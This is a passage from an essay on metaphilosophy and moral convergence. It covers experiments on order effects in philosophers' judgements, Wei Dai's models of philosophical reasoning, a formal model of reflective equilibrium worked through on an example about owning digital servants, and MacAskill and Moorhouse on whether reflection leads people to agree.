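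Dai's argument doesn't depend on which field answers a philosophical question. If neuroscientists worked out which digital minds can suffer, the owners of digital servants would have their answer. The history of the sciences therefore gives some reason for hope. Chalmers mentions the developing science of consciousness as a recent example, though it has not yet produced agreement on the largest questions. But if the more tractable problems tend to leave philosophy for the sciences first, those that remain are probably harder than average, which is a reason to expect less success with them. Chalmers finds that empirical and formal results seldom produce agreement in ethics, so ethical questions may be especially hard to hand over to other fields.

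Some moral questions have stopped being controversial without becoming scientific. Chalmers suggests that whether all people are equal may be one such question, though he thinks philosophers' agreement on it reflects a broader change in society. This is a hopeful sign that humanity can improve its moral views, but it is less clear that philosophical argument caused the change.

### Experiments on philosophers' judgement

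Philosophers often test theories against their judgements about imagined cases. If something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, changes those judgements, they are less reliable as evidence than they seem. Many early experiments on such effects used people with no training in philosophy, and defenders of the method replied that experts would do better. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence.

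Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to give expertise a better chance of reducing this effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them judged a case in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it kills one, and another in which the person stops the boxcar by either pushing a hiker in front of it or dropping someone through a trapdoor.

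Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated flipping the switch 3.2 when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. For pushing the hiker, the difference was only 0.18 standard deviations. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when they saw the switch first, and 56 percent did when they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The larger shift among the ethicists could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that specialists' judgments are more stable.

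Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one version, a disease is about to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, while another has a one in four chance of saving everyone and will otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the description gave the number saved, and 79 percent did when an equivalent description gave the number who would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

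The researchers told half the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects were no smaller. This is good evidence that a minute or two of extra thought doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about the years a philosopher might spend on a book.

The philosophers could reasonably have chosen differently when the wording changed if "200 people will be saved" suggests that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question as on the first. Instead, answers to the second question moved towards an even split, as if people were trying to be consistent with their first answer.

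These results matter for reflective equilibrium, which depends partly on judgements about cases. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers who had seen the cases in one order agreed that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen them in the other order. If this is typical, two people could reach different principles because they read the same examples in a different order. But the later study did not reproduce this result, so it is unclear how often an unstable judgement leads to an unstable principle.

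*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) later tested five well-known biases in a large online study of ethicists and laypeople. Some of the biases affected even the ethicists, but the ethicists had a slight advantage over the laypeople. This advantage is too small to save the expertise defence in its original form, though it suggests that training has some effect.

The problem may also be less widespread than the boxcar experiments suggest. In the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that the order of two similar questions affected philosophers' answers. Of those who chose an answer, 89 percent would flip the switch in one order and 78 percent in the other. But they found no clear order effect in nine other pairs of related questions, such as those about God and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe. Philosophers may be less sure of their views about the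 switch than of their views on other subjects.

A settled view can still have a cause that is irrelevant to whether it is true. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality was related to judgements about free will even among experts in the debate. Persson expects such influences wherever arguments don't settle a question, because something else must then determine which view a person takes. He suggests it may be temperament, a wish to conform, or the influence of a supervisor who can help a student's career.

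These experiments show that an expert's confident judgement about a case can depend on something the expert would consider irrelevant. This is a particular worry for decisions about digital minds, where a company could choose the examples and the wording. None of the experiments measures how often philosophers are right, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare theirs with.

### Hard for humans or hard for anyone

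Besides the fact that solved problems leave philosophy, Chalmers considers six deeper explanations for the lack of convergence, and they have different implications for Dai's argument. If there is no truth to find in some field, people have no reason to wait for philosophers to find it. If people in a dispute are using words differently, the question may be easier than it looks. Chalmers thinks each of these is true of some debates. He has some sympathy with anti-realism about ethics, but points out that it doesn't explain the dispute over moral realism itself. He finds it implausible that people are merely using words differently when they disagree about how mind and body are related, or about many moral questions.

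Three other explanations concern the people who do philosophy. The profession may reward disagreement, human minds may have a flaw that stops them recognising philosophical truths, and evolution may not have selected for philosophical ability. But scientists also have careers to protect, and evolution did not select for skill in abstract mathematics either. The remaining explanation is that philosophical claims are further from any data. Chalmers thinks this comes close to restating the problem. He suspects all the explanations are partly right, but concludes that nobody has yet given a good account of what makes philosophical questions different.

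Without such an account, it is difficult to say whether the questions are beyond human ability. Van Inwagen argues that they probably are. If humans were far above the level of intelligence needed to answer them, he reasons, humans would have done so by now, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were only just at that level. So humans are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for science and mathematics, yet an enormous range of questions in those fields has turned out to be within their reach. Philosophical questions might be within reach too, but he sees no strong reason to believe either that they are or that they aren't.

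Chalmers is more optimistic about what an ideal reasoner could do. In *Constructing the World* (2012), he argued that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical facts and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If so, enhanced humans or machines more intelligent than us might answer questions we have failed to answer. Persson's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because greater intelligence would not supply a premise that needs no support.

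Dai's premise doesn't depend on who is right about this. It requires only that people are unlikely to answer the questions soon by carrying on as they are, which the historical record supports well. What people should do about it is less clear. If humans are capable of answering the questions, more time and better methods might be enough. But if van Inwagen is right, even thousands of years of reflection could fail unless people also became more intelligent. Chalmers recommends that philosophers assume the questions are answerable and keep working on them. That is sensible advice for someone choosing how to spend a career, but a government with a deadline also needs a plan in case the assumption is false.

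## What a theory of philosophical reasoning would have to explain

Chalmers found no good account of what makes philosophical questions different from others. Anyone relying on philosophical reasoning for an irreversible decision would need that account and much more. Suppose the government that must rule on digital servants asks a panel of philosophers for advice, and after a year of argument the panel reports that nobody may own the servants. The government could reasonably ask why it should believe this, and whether another year of argument would have changed the panel's mind.

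### Five things to explain

To answer the government, a theory of philosophical reasoning would have to explain at least:

- how people make progress on a question when they have no agreed method for answering it
- what makes an argument good, as opposed to merely persuasive
- when people have reflected enough to act on their conclusion
- how much an intuition about a case counts as evidence, and why
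- how people can discover that they have overlooked a whole class of problems.

If a lawyer persuades a panel but would have done so whichever side she argued, her success is no evidence for her conclusion. A good kind of argument should persuade people more often when its conclusion is true than when it is false. To find out which kinds do, we need a way to judge conclusions that doesn't depend on how convincing people find the arguments for them.

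Intuitions raise a similar problem. The panel may feel strongly that it is wrong to own a contented servant. The feeling is evidence only if people are more likely to have it when owning the servant is wrong than when it isn't. If they are three times as likely, someone who was 50 percent confident that it is wrong should become 75 percent confident. If evolution or upbringing would have produced the feeling either way, it shouldn't change her confidence. But nobody knows how to measure these probabilities, and any estimate depends on a view about where intuitions come from.

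Overlooked problems are the hardest to plan for, because a panel can reason carefully about every question on its list without discovering which questions are missing.

One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept hopelessly broad, and the range of this list may seem to support that. But the same reader gave a good counterexample: people found correct ways to think about computation. Before the 1930s, "following a definite procedure" was a vague idea that covered everything from long division to looking up a word in a dictionary. Then Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others proposed exact definitions that looked quite different, and proved that they picked out the same functions. Nobody knows whether philosophical reasoning has a similar unity. If it doesn't, people can still study the items on the list separately, as psychologists already do when they test how the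 order of cases affects judgement.

### Understanding philosophy as well as mathematics

Dai would count metaphilosophy as solved if we understood philosophy at least as well as we understand mathematics. Mathematicians can define a proof as a series of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check whether a purported proof meets this definition, and the axioms of set theory are enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

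Dai thinks we also understand science fairly well. In a reply to the April 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he gives Solomonoff induction as a formal account of it. This is a rule for predicting the next observation in a series. Every computer program that could have produced the observations so far gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The rule then combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. Nobody can fully carry out this rule, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. Dai calls both accounts "very far from perfect", but he knows of nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

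A theory of philosophical reasoning could meet Dai's standard and still leave some philosophical questions open. Mathematicians understand proof very well, but they can't settle every mathematical question. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, there are statements that nobody can prove or refute from those axioms.

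Mathematicians, like physicists, had reliable methods long before they had an exact account of them, which counts somewhat against the strong claim. But mathematicians could usually agree on whether a particular proof worked, while philosophers often can't agree on whether an argument does.

### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy in several overlapping ways. One starts from distributional shift, a machine learning problem in which a system has to handle situations unlike those it was trained on. A program trained only on images of cats and dogs may label a horse "dog" with high confidence. People can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, and Dai thinks philosophy starts from that confusion.

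One of Dai's examples is a well-known puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to endure fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. People learn from experience that torture is far worse than a moment's irritation and that harm to many is worse than the same harm to one, but not what to think when these lessons conflict on such a scale. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning may let people extend their concepts to such cases in a principled way, whereas the learning systems he knew in 2019 extrapolated more or less at random.

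A commenter suggested that probability theory already explains the feeling of confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, you become almost certain that it always will. If it then lands tails, your beliefs about the coin spread out over more possibilities, and you feel confused. The feeling is useful because it prompts you to investigate before you bet again.

This is a plausible account of why confusion exists, but it covers only cases where the person had already considered the right answer, as when someone predicting a coin toss knows that it can land tails. Someone who asks whether a thousand identical minds count once or a thousand times may not have a set of possible answers to assign probabilities to, and part of her task is to come up with them.

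Dai thinks philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but only very slowly, so it makes sense to use philosophy to find faster methods. For example, philosophers helped work out how experiments can support a theory, rather than working out the laws of chemistry by debating each reaction. Metaphilosophy would similarly use philosophy to look for faster ways to answer philosophical questions.

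### Debate with no fixed number of rounds

Dai compares the use of proofs in mathematics to problems in the computer science class NP. If the answer to such a problem is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly, although finding it may take a very long time. Mathematicians sometimes need another round or two to find and repair mistakes in a proof, but then the debate ends.

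When a critic of the company argues that nobody may own the servants, the lawyer can object, the critic can reply, and the lawyer can object to the reply. For the critic's argument to survive one round, every objection must have a good reply. To survive two, every objection must have a reply that can itself be defended against every further objection. If ten responses are worth considering at each turn, there are a thousand possible debates of three turns and ten billion of ten turns. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical problem.

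Another commenter explained why the debate has no natural end. Mathematicians agree on which steps are allowed, so no new objection can undermine a correct proof. In philosophy, someone may always find a reason to reject a step that everyone had accepted, and someone else may find a reason to reject that reason.

This model shows why a panel can't prove its conclusion by surviving a certain number of objections. Its implications for any particular question are less clear. Dai reasons that a method that can solve every problem in a large class must take at least as much work as the hardest problem in the class requires. But the question about the servants may be one of the easier problems, and two or three rounds might be enough. The model also leaves out what makes a reply good, and without that nobody can tell who is winning.

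### A machine that can revise its answer

Dai also compares philosophy to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine. An ordinary computer program prints its answer and stops, but this machine can run forever and change what it has already written. It solves a problem if, after a finite number of changes, it leaves the right answer in place permanently.

Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which is to say of any given program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this correctly in every case. The revising machine does it in three steps:

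1. It writes "never halts".
2. It runs the program one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, it changes the answer to "halts".

If the program stops after a million steps, the machine's answer is wrong for a million steps and right from then on. If the program never stops, the answer is right from the start. The machine changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right.

In general, nobody can tell when the machine's answer is final. Suppose the program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. After a billion steps, the machine's answer is still "never halts". That answer may be correct, or the program may be about to stop. Running the program for longer can't show that it will never stop, though a mathematical proof could.

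There could be no general test for whether the machine's answer is final, either. If there were, we could run the machine until its answer passed the test. That would solve the halting problem by ordinary means, which Turing proved impossible.

Dai thinks philosophers are in much the same position. They keep changing their minds in response to new arguments, and even if they have found the right answer, they may not know it. They are worse off in that nobody has proved that people will end up with the right answer, as we can for the machine. Everyone can also recognise one of the machine's answers as final, because a program that has stopped stays stopped. The nearest thing in philosophy may be a counterexample like the stopped clock, which has still not convinced everyone.

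An understanding of philosophy like Turing's understanding of computation, which was good enough to prove what computation can't do, would satisfy Dai. One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* took the halting problem as a reason to think that metaphilosophy has no solution, but this would be a good objection only to a method that promised to answer every question.

If such a machine were your only way to solve some important problems, you would try to find out how it worked and build copies. If you couldn't, you would protect it from anything that might interfere with it. Dai sees this as a reason to protect the process by which people argue and change their minds.

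### Proposing, evaluating and updating

Dai's most detailed model divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments. They evaluate the ones they have. What they hear also changes a hidden state, which affects what they propose next and how they evaluate it.

We can write this as a loop. Let *h* be a person's hidden state. She draws a new argument *a* from a probability distribution *P*(*a* | *h*), scores it as *E*(*a*, *h*), and moves to a new state *h′* = *U*(*h*, *a*). Suppose a slave owner reads the memoirs of an escaped slave who had once been proud of his master's trust. She may not change her opinion about her servant that day. But the next time someone says that the servant is happy, she may find the argument weaker than before and think of objections that would not have occurred to her earlier.

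Dai warned that a system trained on philosophers' writings would not have access to the hidden state. He also doubts that machine learning could capture how people propose ideas, because there are few examples to learn from.

One approach is to understand only evaluation and then search for the argument with the highest score. If the evaluation has any flaws, a powerful search is likely to find arguments that exploit them, and the winning argument might be the most persuasive one rather than the best. Dai accepts that this approach could work, but he sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe in the long run.

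Dai's model shows where to look for an explanation but doesn't provide one. A conspiracy theorist also proposes ideas, evaluates them and changes her way of thinking. The fault in her reasoning must lie in how she does these things, and the model places no limits on *P*, *E* or *U*.

### Whether the theory is easier to find than the answers

If metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, it may be as hard as the questions it is meant to help with. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* said that if someone who couldn't understand mathematics proposed to work on its foundations instead, we would doubt that he could contribute much.

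Another commenter thought people would have to solve many philosophical problems before they could solve metaphilosophy. To be confident that a procedure would give the right answer about consciousness, you would already need to know a lot about consciousness or similar problems. Solving philosophical problems may also be easier than specifying how to solve them, just as walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. On this view, the most promising approach is for philosophers to solve many separate problems first. They might then notice that a few techniques had produced most of the solutions, and find reasons to expect those techniques to work on new problems.

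Dai replied that a general problem can be easier to solve than a particular one. Someone who understands good decision-making in general could write a program that handles a complicated decision she doesn't understand herself. He also thought the comparison with walking missed the point, because people already know how to do philosophy, if slowly, and the task is to find out what they are doing. There is some support for his first point in algebra, where a pupil who learns the quadratic formula can solve quadratic equations she has never seen. But she can check each solution by substituting it into the equation, and nobody can check a theory of philosophical reasoning so easily.

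Neither commenter showed that metaphilosophy is as hard as the rest of philosophy put together, and Dai did not show that it is easier. He described work on it as unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it did. He also thought somebody should try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard, because he didn't know how else to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress.

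### Analysing old concepts and inventing new ones

Many twentieth-century philosophers thought their main task was to analyse concepts. They proposed conditions for applying a concept, such as justified true belief for knowledge, and looked for cases that met the conditions but didn't seem to fall under the concept. This view of philosophy clearly explains how intuitions provide evidence. People who use the word "know" correctly have some grasp of what it means, so when they judge that someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, they give evidence about their concept of knowledge.

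Conceptual analysis is less helpful with unfamiliar cases. People developed their concept of consent among beings whose desires nobody had designed, so the concept may not settle whether a servant can consent to serve when its makers gave it the desire to serve. Even if it did, the servant's owner could still ask whether she ought to use that concept or a better one.

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, Thane Ruthenis treats the invention of concepts as central to philosophical reasoning. Ruthenis describes this reasoning as finding a set of concepts that divides some part of reality into pieces that people can study separately. Chemists, for example, can study molecules without knowing any economics.

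To make this more exact, Ruthenis borrows an idea from the AI researcher John Wentworth. Let *L* be a collection of detailed facts, *Lᵢ* any one of them, and *H* a short description in terms of the new concepts. The concepts are good if *P*(*Lᵢ* | *H*, the rest of *L*) ≈ *P*(*Lᵢ* | *H*), meaning that once you know *H*, you learn almost nothing more about *Lᵢ* from the other details. If *L* describes the fragments of a spinning gear, *H* would include the gear's speed and material. Once you know these, you learn little more about one fragment by examining another.

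Good concepts should also work for new examples of the same kind. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some metals gain weight when they burn, so defenders of the theory had to say that phlogiston sometimes had negative weight. They had fitted their concept too closely to the first cases they studied. Ruthenis thinks finding new concepts is usually harder than applying known ones, because it involves searching through many possible ways to divide up the facts.

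This is a promising account of how people make progress without an agreed method, at least on questions about how the world works, but it explains less about ethics. Two concepts of consent might differ over whether desires installed by a manufacturer count, and people using either concept could predict everything the servants do equally well. Ruthenis takes continued disagreement about a field's concepts as a sign that nobody has found the right ones yet, but in this dispute more accurate predictions might not produce agreement.

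### Williamson's view that philosophy is one science among others

Williamson thinks that philosophers have exaggerated how special their subject is. In *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*, Chen (2022) broadly agrees with him and reports his view that philosophers study the same world as other scientists. A philosopher who asks what time is wants to know about time, not about the word "time" or our concept of it. On this view, philosophers, like mathematicians, work mostly in an armchair, using deduction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). They make progress mainly by building better models, as natural scientists often do, rather than by finding generalisations without exceptions.

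*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* adds that Williamson sees philosophical progress as the work of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. He usually defends his view by arguing that each supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences either rests on a wrong description of one of them or doesn't matter much.

If Williamson is right, AI systems that can do natural science and mathematics should also be able to do philosophy, because the methods overlap and many copies of a system could work on small problems at once. The post's author thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai replied by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand it so much less well than the others.

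One possible answer, from a commenter, is that geometers can define points and lines and then start their proofs, but philosophers also have to ask where such categories come from, and must use other categories to do it. The post's author replied that every science uses concepts that might be misleading, so philosophy may differ only in degree. But the difference in degree could be large enough to matter. A physicist can usually finish an experiment without rethinking the concept of measurement, while someone who asks whether the servants consent may find that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what consent is.

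On Williamson's view, good arguments support the theory that best explains the evidence. In ethics, though, people disagree about what the evidence is. A critic of the company would say that any acceptable theory must explain why it is wrong to own a contented servant, while the lawyer would say that it isn't wrong, so there is nothing to explain. The view also suggests that people should act on their best current theory and revise it later, as engineers do. This is reasonable advice only for decisions that they can reverse.

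### A formula for reflective equilibrium

Some philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as the method of philosophy, but critics complain that nobody has said exactly what it involves. In response, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns it into a procedure a computer can carry out.

Their model contains a fixed set of sentences, with the negation of each, and fixed facts about which sentences imply which. A person's commitments *C* are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her theory *T* is a consistent set of principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model scores her state by a weighted sum:

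*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1, and each measure equals 1 at its best.

- Account is 1 − (*d*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. To find *d*, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no opinion.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
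- Faithfulness is 1 − (*e*/*N*)², where *e* is the number of her original commitments that she has dropped or reversed.

She starts with her original commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest *Z*. She then keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest *Z*. She repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends because there are finitely many possible states and *Z* never goes down.

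Beisbart and colleagues test the model on seven sentences that they leave without a meaning. The following sentences fit the logical relations in their example:

1. It is wrong to own any conscious being.
2. It is wrong to own something if, and only if, it wants to be free.
3. It is wrong to own a conscious being whose wishes nobody can discover.
4. It is wrong to own a conscious servant that wants only to serve.
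5. It is wrong to own a conscious servant that wants to be free.
6. It is permissible to own a contented dog.
7. It is permissible to own a calculator.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. Suppose an owner starts with sentences 3 to 7, which many people would find sensible, and the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. Her reflection could go as follows.

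| Step | What she changes | *Z* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts sentences 2 and 3 as her theory | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accepts sentence 2 and rejects sentences 1 and 4 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops sentence 3 from her theory | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stops accepting sentence 3 | 0.992 |

No further change improves her score. She began by thinking it wrong to own a contented servant and now thinks it permissible. But at the first step, sentences 1 and 7 would have made an equally good theory, and the computer breaks such ties at random. If it had chosen 1 and 7, she would have ended up with sentence 1 as her only principle. She would still have condemned the company, but would also have decided that nobody may own a dog.

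Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of commitments. It reached the highest possible *Z* in 95 percent of runs, and in 75 percent of those the final commitments matched the theory's content exactly. When they used the four starting points they had studied in detail and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 percent. So the step-by-step procedure usually finds the state that is best according to the formula.

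The model shows that reflective equilibrium is a consistent idea, and it gives an exact rule for when to stop. But the owner stops when no allowed change would raise her score, which can happen even if her conclusion is false. The model treats all her original commitments as equally secure, though Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add weights. It also gives her credit for keeping a belief she got from the company's advertising. And because the set of sentences is fixed, she can't discover a problem that nobody wrote down at the start. Different people may also reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) ran simulations with another model and found that communities rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

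### Whether there is a right method

The formula needs weights but doesn't determine them. If we swap the weights of systematicity and faithfulness in the example, the owner scores highest by keeping all five of her original beliefs alongside a theory that contradicts one of them. Beisbart and colleagues require an equilibrium to be consistent, so they would not count this state as one, and with these weights she cannot reach an equilibrium. They suggest that one set of weights may define the method, that the right weights may depend on the topic, or that each person may choose her own. If each person chooses, the method might give little specific guidance.

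The reader who doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy compared philosophical methods to algorithms for training neural networks. Some work better than others on the problems people care about, but none is best for everything. The comparison is good, and it leaves plenty to study. A person who gives all the weight to faithfulness never corrects any belief she started with, while one who gives it all to systematicity adopts a tidy theory and ignores whether it fits what she believes. People can see that both are bad ways to reason without knowing the best weights, or even whether there are any.

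Another reader argued that if there is no right method, people have more reason to think about methods before they hand decisions to AI systems. A capable system might discover a right method for itself if one existed, but otherwise people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse, and a smarter system can't simply discover the answer for them.

### How anyone could tell that the theory was right

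A theory could account for everything on the list and still be false. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked how we would know we had solved metaphilosophy, and proposed a test. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and compare them with each other and with human reasoning not used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, researchers could begin to trust them. Their answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

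Dai thought this was much riskier than gaining a real understanding. All the models might fail on some class of philosophical problems, and researchers wouldn't know to test for it if they hadn't realised such problems existed. Models that learned from the same people might also share those people's mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

The reader who called metaphilosophy too broad wanted philosophers to test their thinking against the world, as physicists do with particle accelerators. He expected to learn more philosophy by founding a company than by thinking in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the reader answered that it had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding his own values. Running a company can expose false beliefs about what people want and how they behave, but a company that sold contented servants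 might prosper for centuries without any evidence that owning them was wrong.

Researchers could also test a theory of philosophical reasoning against history. They could apply it to the arguments about slavery that people knew in 1700 and see whether it favoured abolition. If it supported the slaveholders, that would be a strong reason to reject it. If it favoured abolition and gave good answers in other old disputes, people would have some reason to trust it on new ones. Researchers would need to choose disputes whose outcomes they are confident about, and make sure nobody had designed the theory to fit those disputes. Even then, they could test it only on mistakes people have already recognised.

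## Whether people who reflect would come to agree

Even without a theory of philosophical reasoning, people might reach the right answers if they had enough time, accurate information and good advice. When MacAskill and Moorhouse showed readers drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a surprising number believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future. These readers thought that, in the right conditions, he would work out what is valuable and come to want it.

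If those who expect reflection to lead people to agree are right, a mostly-great future could be likely even though it is a narrow target. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to shape metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight.

### Aiming at whatever is best

The optimists expect what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". In a society with digital servants, for example, most people with power would come to the right view about owning them and want to act on it. The definition assumes reasonably good conditions, in which nothing, such as an early lock-in, would stop these people from creating a mostly-great future.

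The convergence also requires people to be motivated to do whatever is best. Suppose two legislators vote to free the servants, believing this is best. One cares about the servants' freedom and would vote the same way even if she learned that something else was better. The other wants to do whatever is best, so she would change her vote. Philosophers say that the first legislator wants the good *de re* (the thing itself) and the second wants it *de dicto* (under that description). MacAskill and Moorhouse count only *de dicto* motivation, which also gives people a reason to look for their own mistakes.

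### Present agreement and a hundred-mile walk

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their moral disputes are partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Perhaps humans already share most of their values, and better information would resolve their remaining disagreements.

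MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately value. Hedonists and their critics might make many improvements together before reaching a point where pursuing the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other.

People also agree partly because dissenters face pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the United States government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement that depends on such pressure may not last if people need one another's approval less.

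People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start walking from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views. If two people each take one-metre steps in random directions, the typical (root mean square) distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) metres. That is about 4.5 metres after 10 steps and about 570 metres after 100 miles, which is roughly 160,000 steps.

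This picture leaves out anything that might draw the walkers together. If each step also took them 1 percent of the way towards the same landmark, they would typically end up about 10 metres apart, however long they walked. In ethics, the landmark might be a view with much better arguments than its rivals, or an experience so good that anyone who has it recognises its value. The random walk therefore shows why present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it is not evidence against a landmark.

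### Past moral progress

Over the last few centuries, most societies have come to condemn slavery and to accept that women should have the same rights as men. The World Values Survey finds that as societies grow richer, people tend to put less weight on tradition and survival and more on reason and self-expression. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people improved their values because they became wiser and better educated, they might keep improving them.

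MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this weak evidence, because people with modern values will naturally see a trend towards modern values as progress. The trend may also have causes that won't last. Liberal societies may have spread their values because they did well economically, and they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. Chance may have played a large part too. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might hold much more authoritarian values and see them as progress.

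The record also looks more mixed under some moral views. A total utilitarian, for example, might regret that families became much smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy.

Their most convincing reply is that oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Contented digital servants would have no wish to. People have sometimes protected beings that could not speak for themselves, as when the British Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822. But factory farming came later, so such concern can't reliably replace pressure from the victims.

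### Better advice and greater wealth

Superintelligent advisors could correct people's factual mistakes, introduce arguments no human has thought of, and simulate how each person's views would change over millions of years. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would act on the results. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present but suspect that after countless years of reflection you would think the money should go to strangers. You would probably still buy the present. Politicians tend to choose advisors who share their outlook and help them pursue it, and people might choose AI advisors in the same way.

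Wealth might make people more willing to do good. After explosive economic growth, those who decide how to use the universe's resources could be millions of times richer than people are today. As people get richer, extra spending does less to satisfy most selfish desires, but it may satisfy the desire to help others almost as much as before. Suppose a woman gets ln(*s*) units of satisfaction from spending £*s* on herself and one unit from every £1 million she spends on others. She would keep the first £1 million and give away the rest, which would be 99.9 percent of a £1 billion fortune.

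The calculation shows that a weak preference can determine how someone spends nearly all of a large fortune, if the value of satisfying it levels off slowly enough. But the preference need not be altruistic. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to fill them with shrines to himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as only weak evidence of what much richer people would do.

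Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. People who care about future generations have a reason to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. If altruists began with 1 percent of all wealth and their fortunes grew at 3 percent a year while everyone else's grew at 2 percent, they would own half of all wealth after about 470 years. That would be too late if people made the most important decisions this century. Selfish people and people devoted to a mistaken cause can also be patient.

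### Convergence with and without moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is metaethical. They think convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true, though for different reasons in each case.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it without wanting to act on it, which externalists think is possible. But if internalists are right that moral beliefs always motivate people, people might avoid learning it, as someone who wants to keep her money may avoid a lecture about her duty to give to charity. Owners of digital servants would have a similar reason not to ask whether owning them is wrong.

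If realism is false, there may be nothing to bring people to the same view. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it, so by your standard other people would converge on the correct view only if they adopted your present preferences. There is more room for agreement if what is better depends on what you would prefer after reflection. But if each person reflects in the way she favours, people will differ in their methods as well as their starting points. They may give different weight to intuitions, find different arguments persuasive, and differ in how far they are willing to move from their present values.

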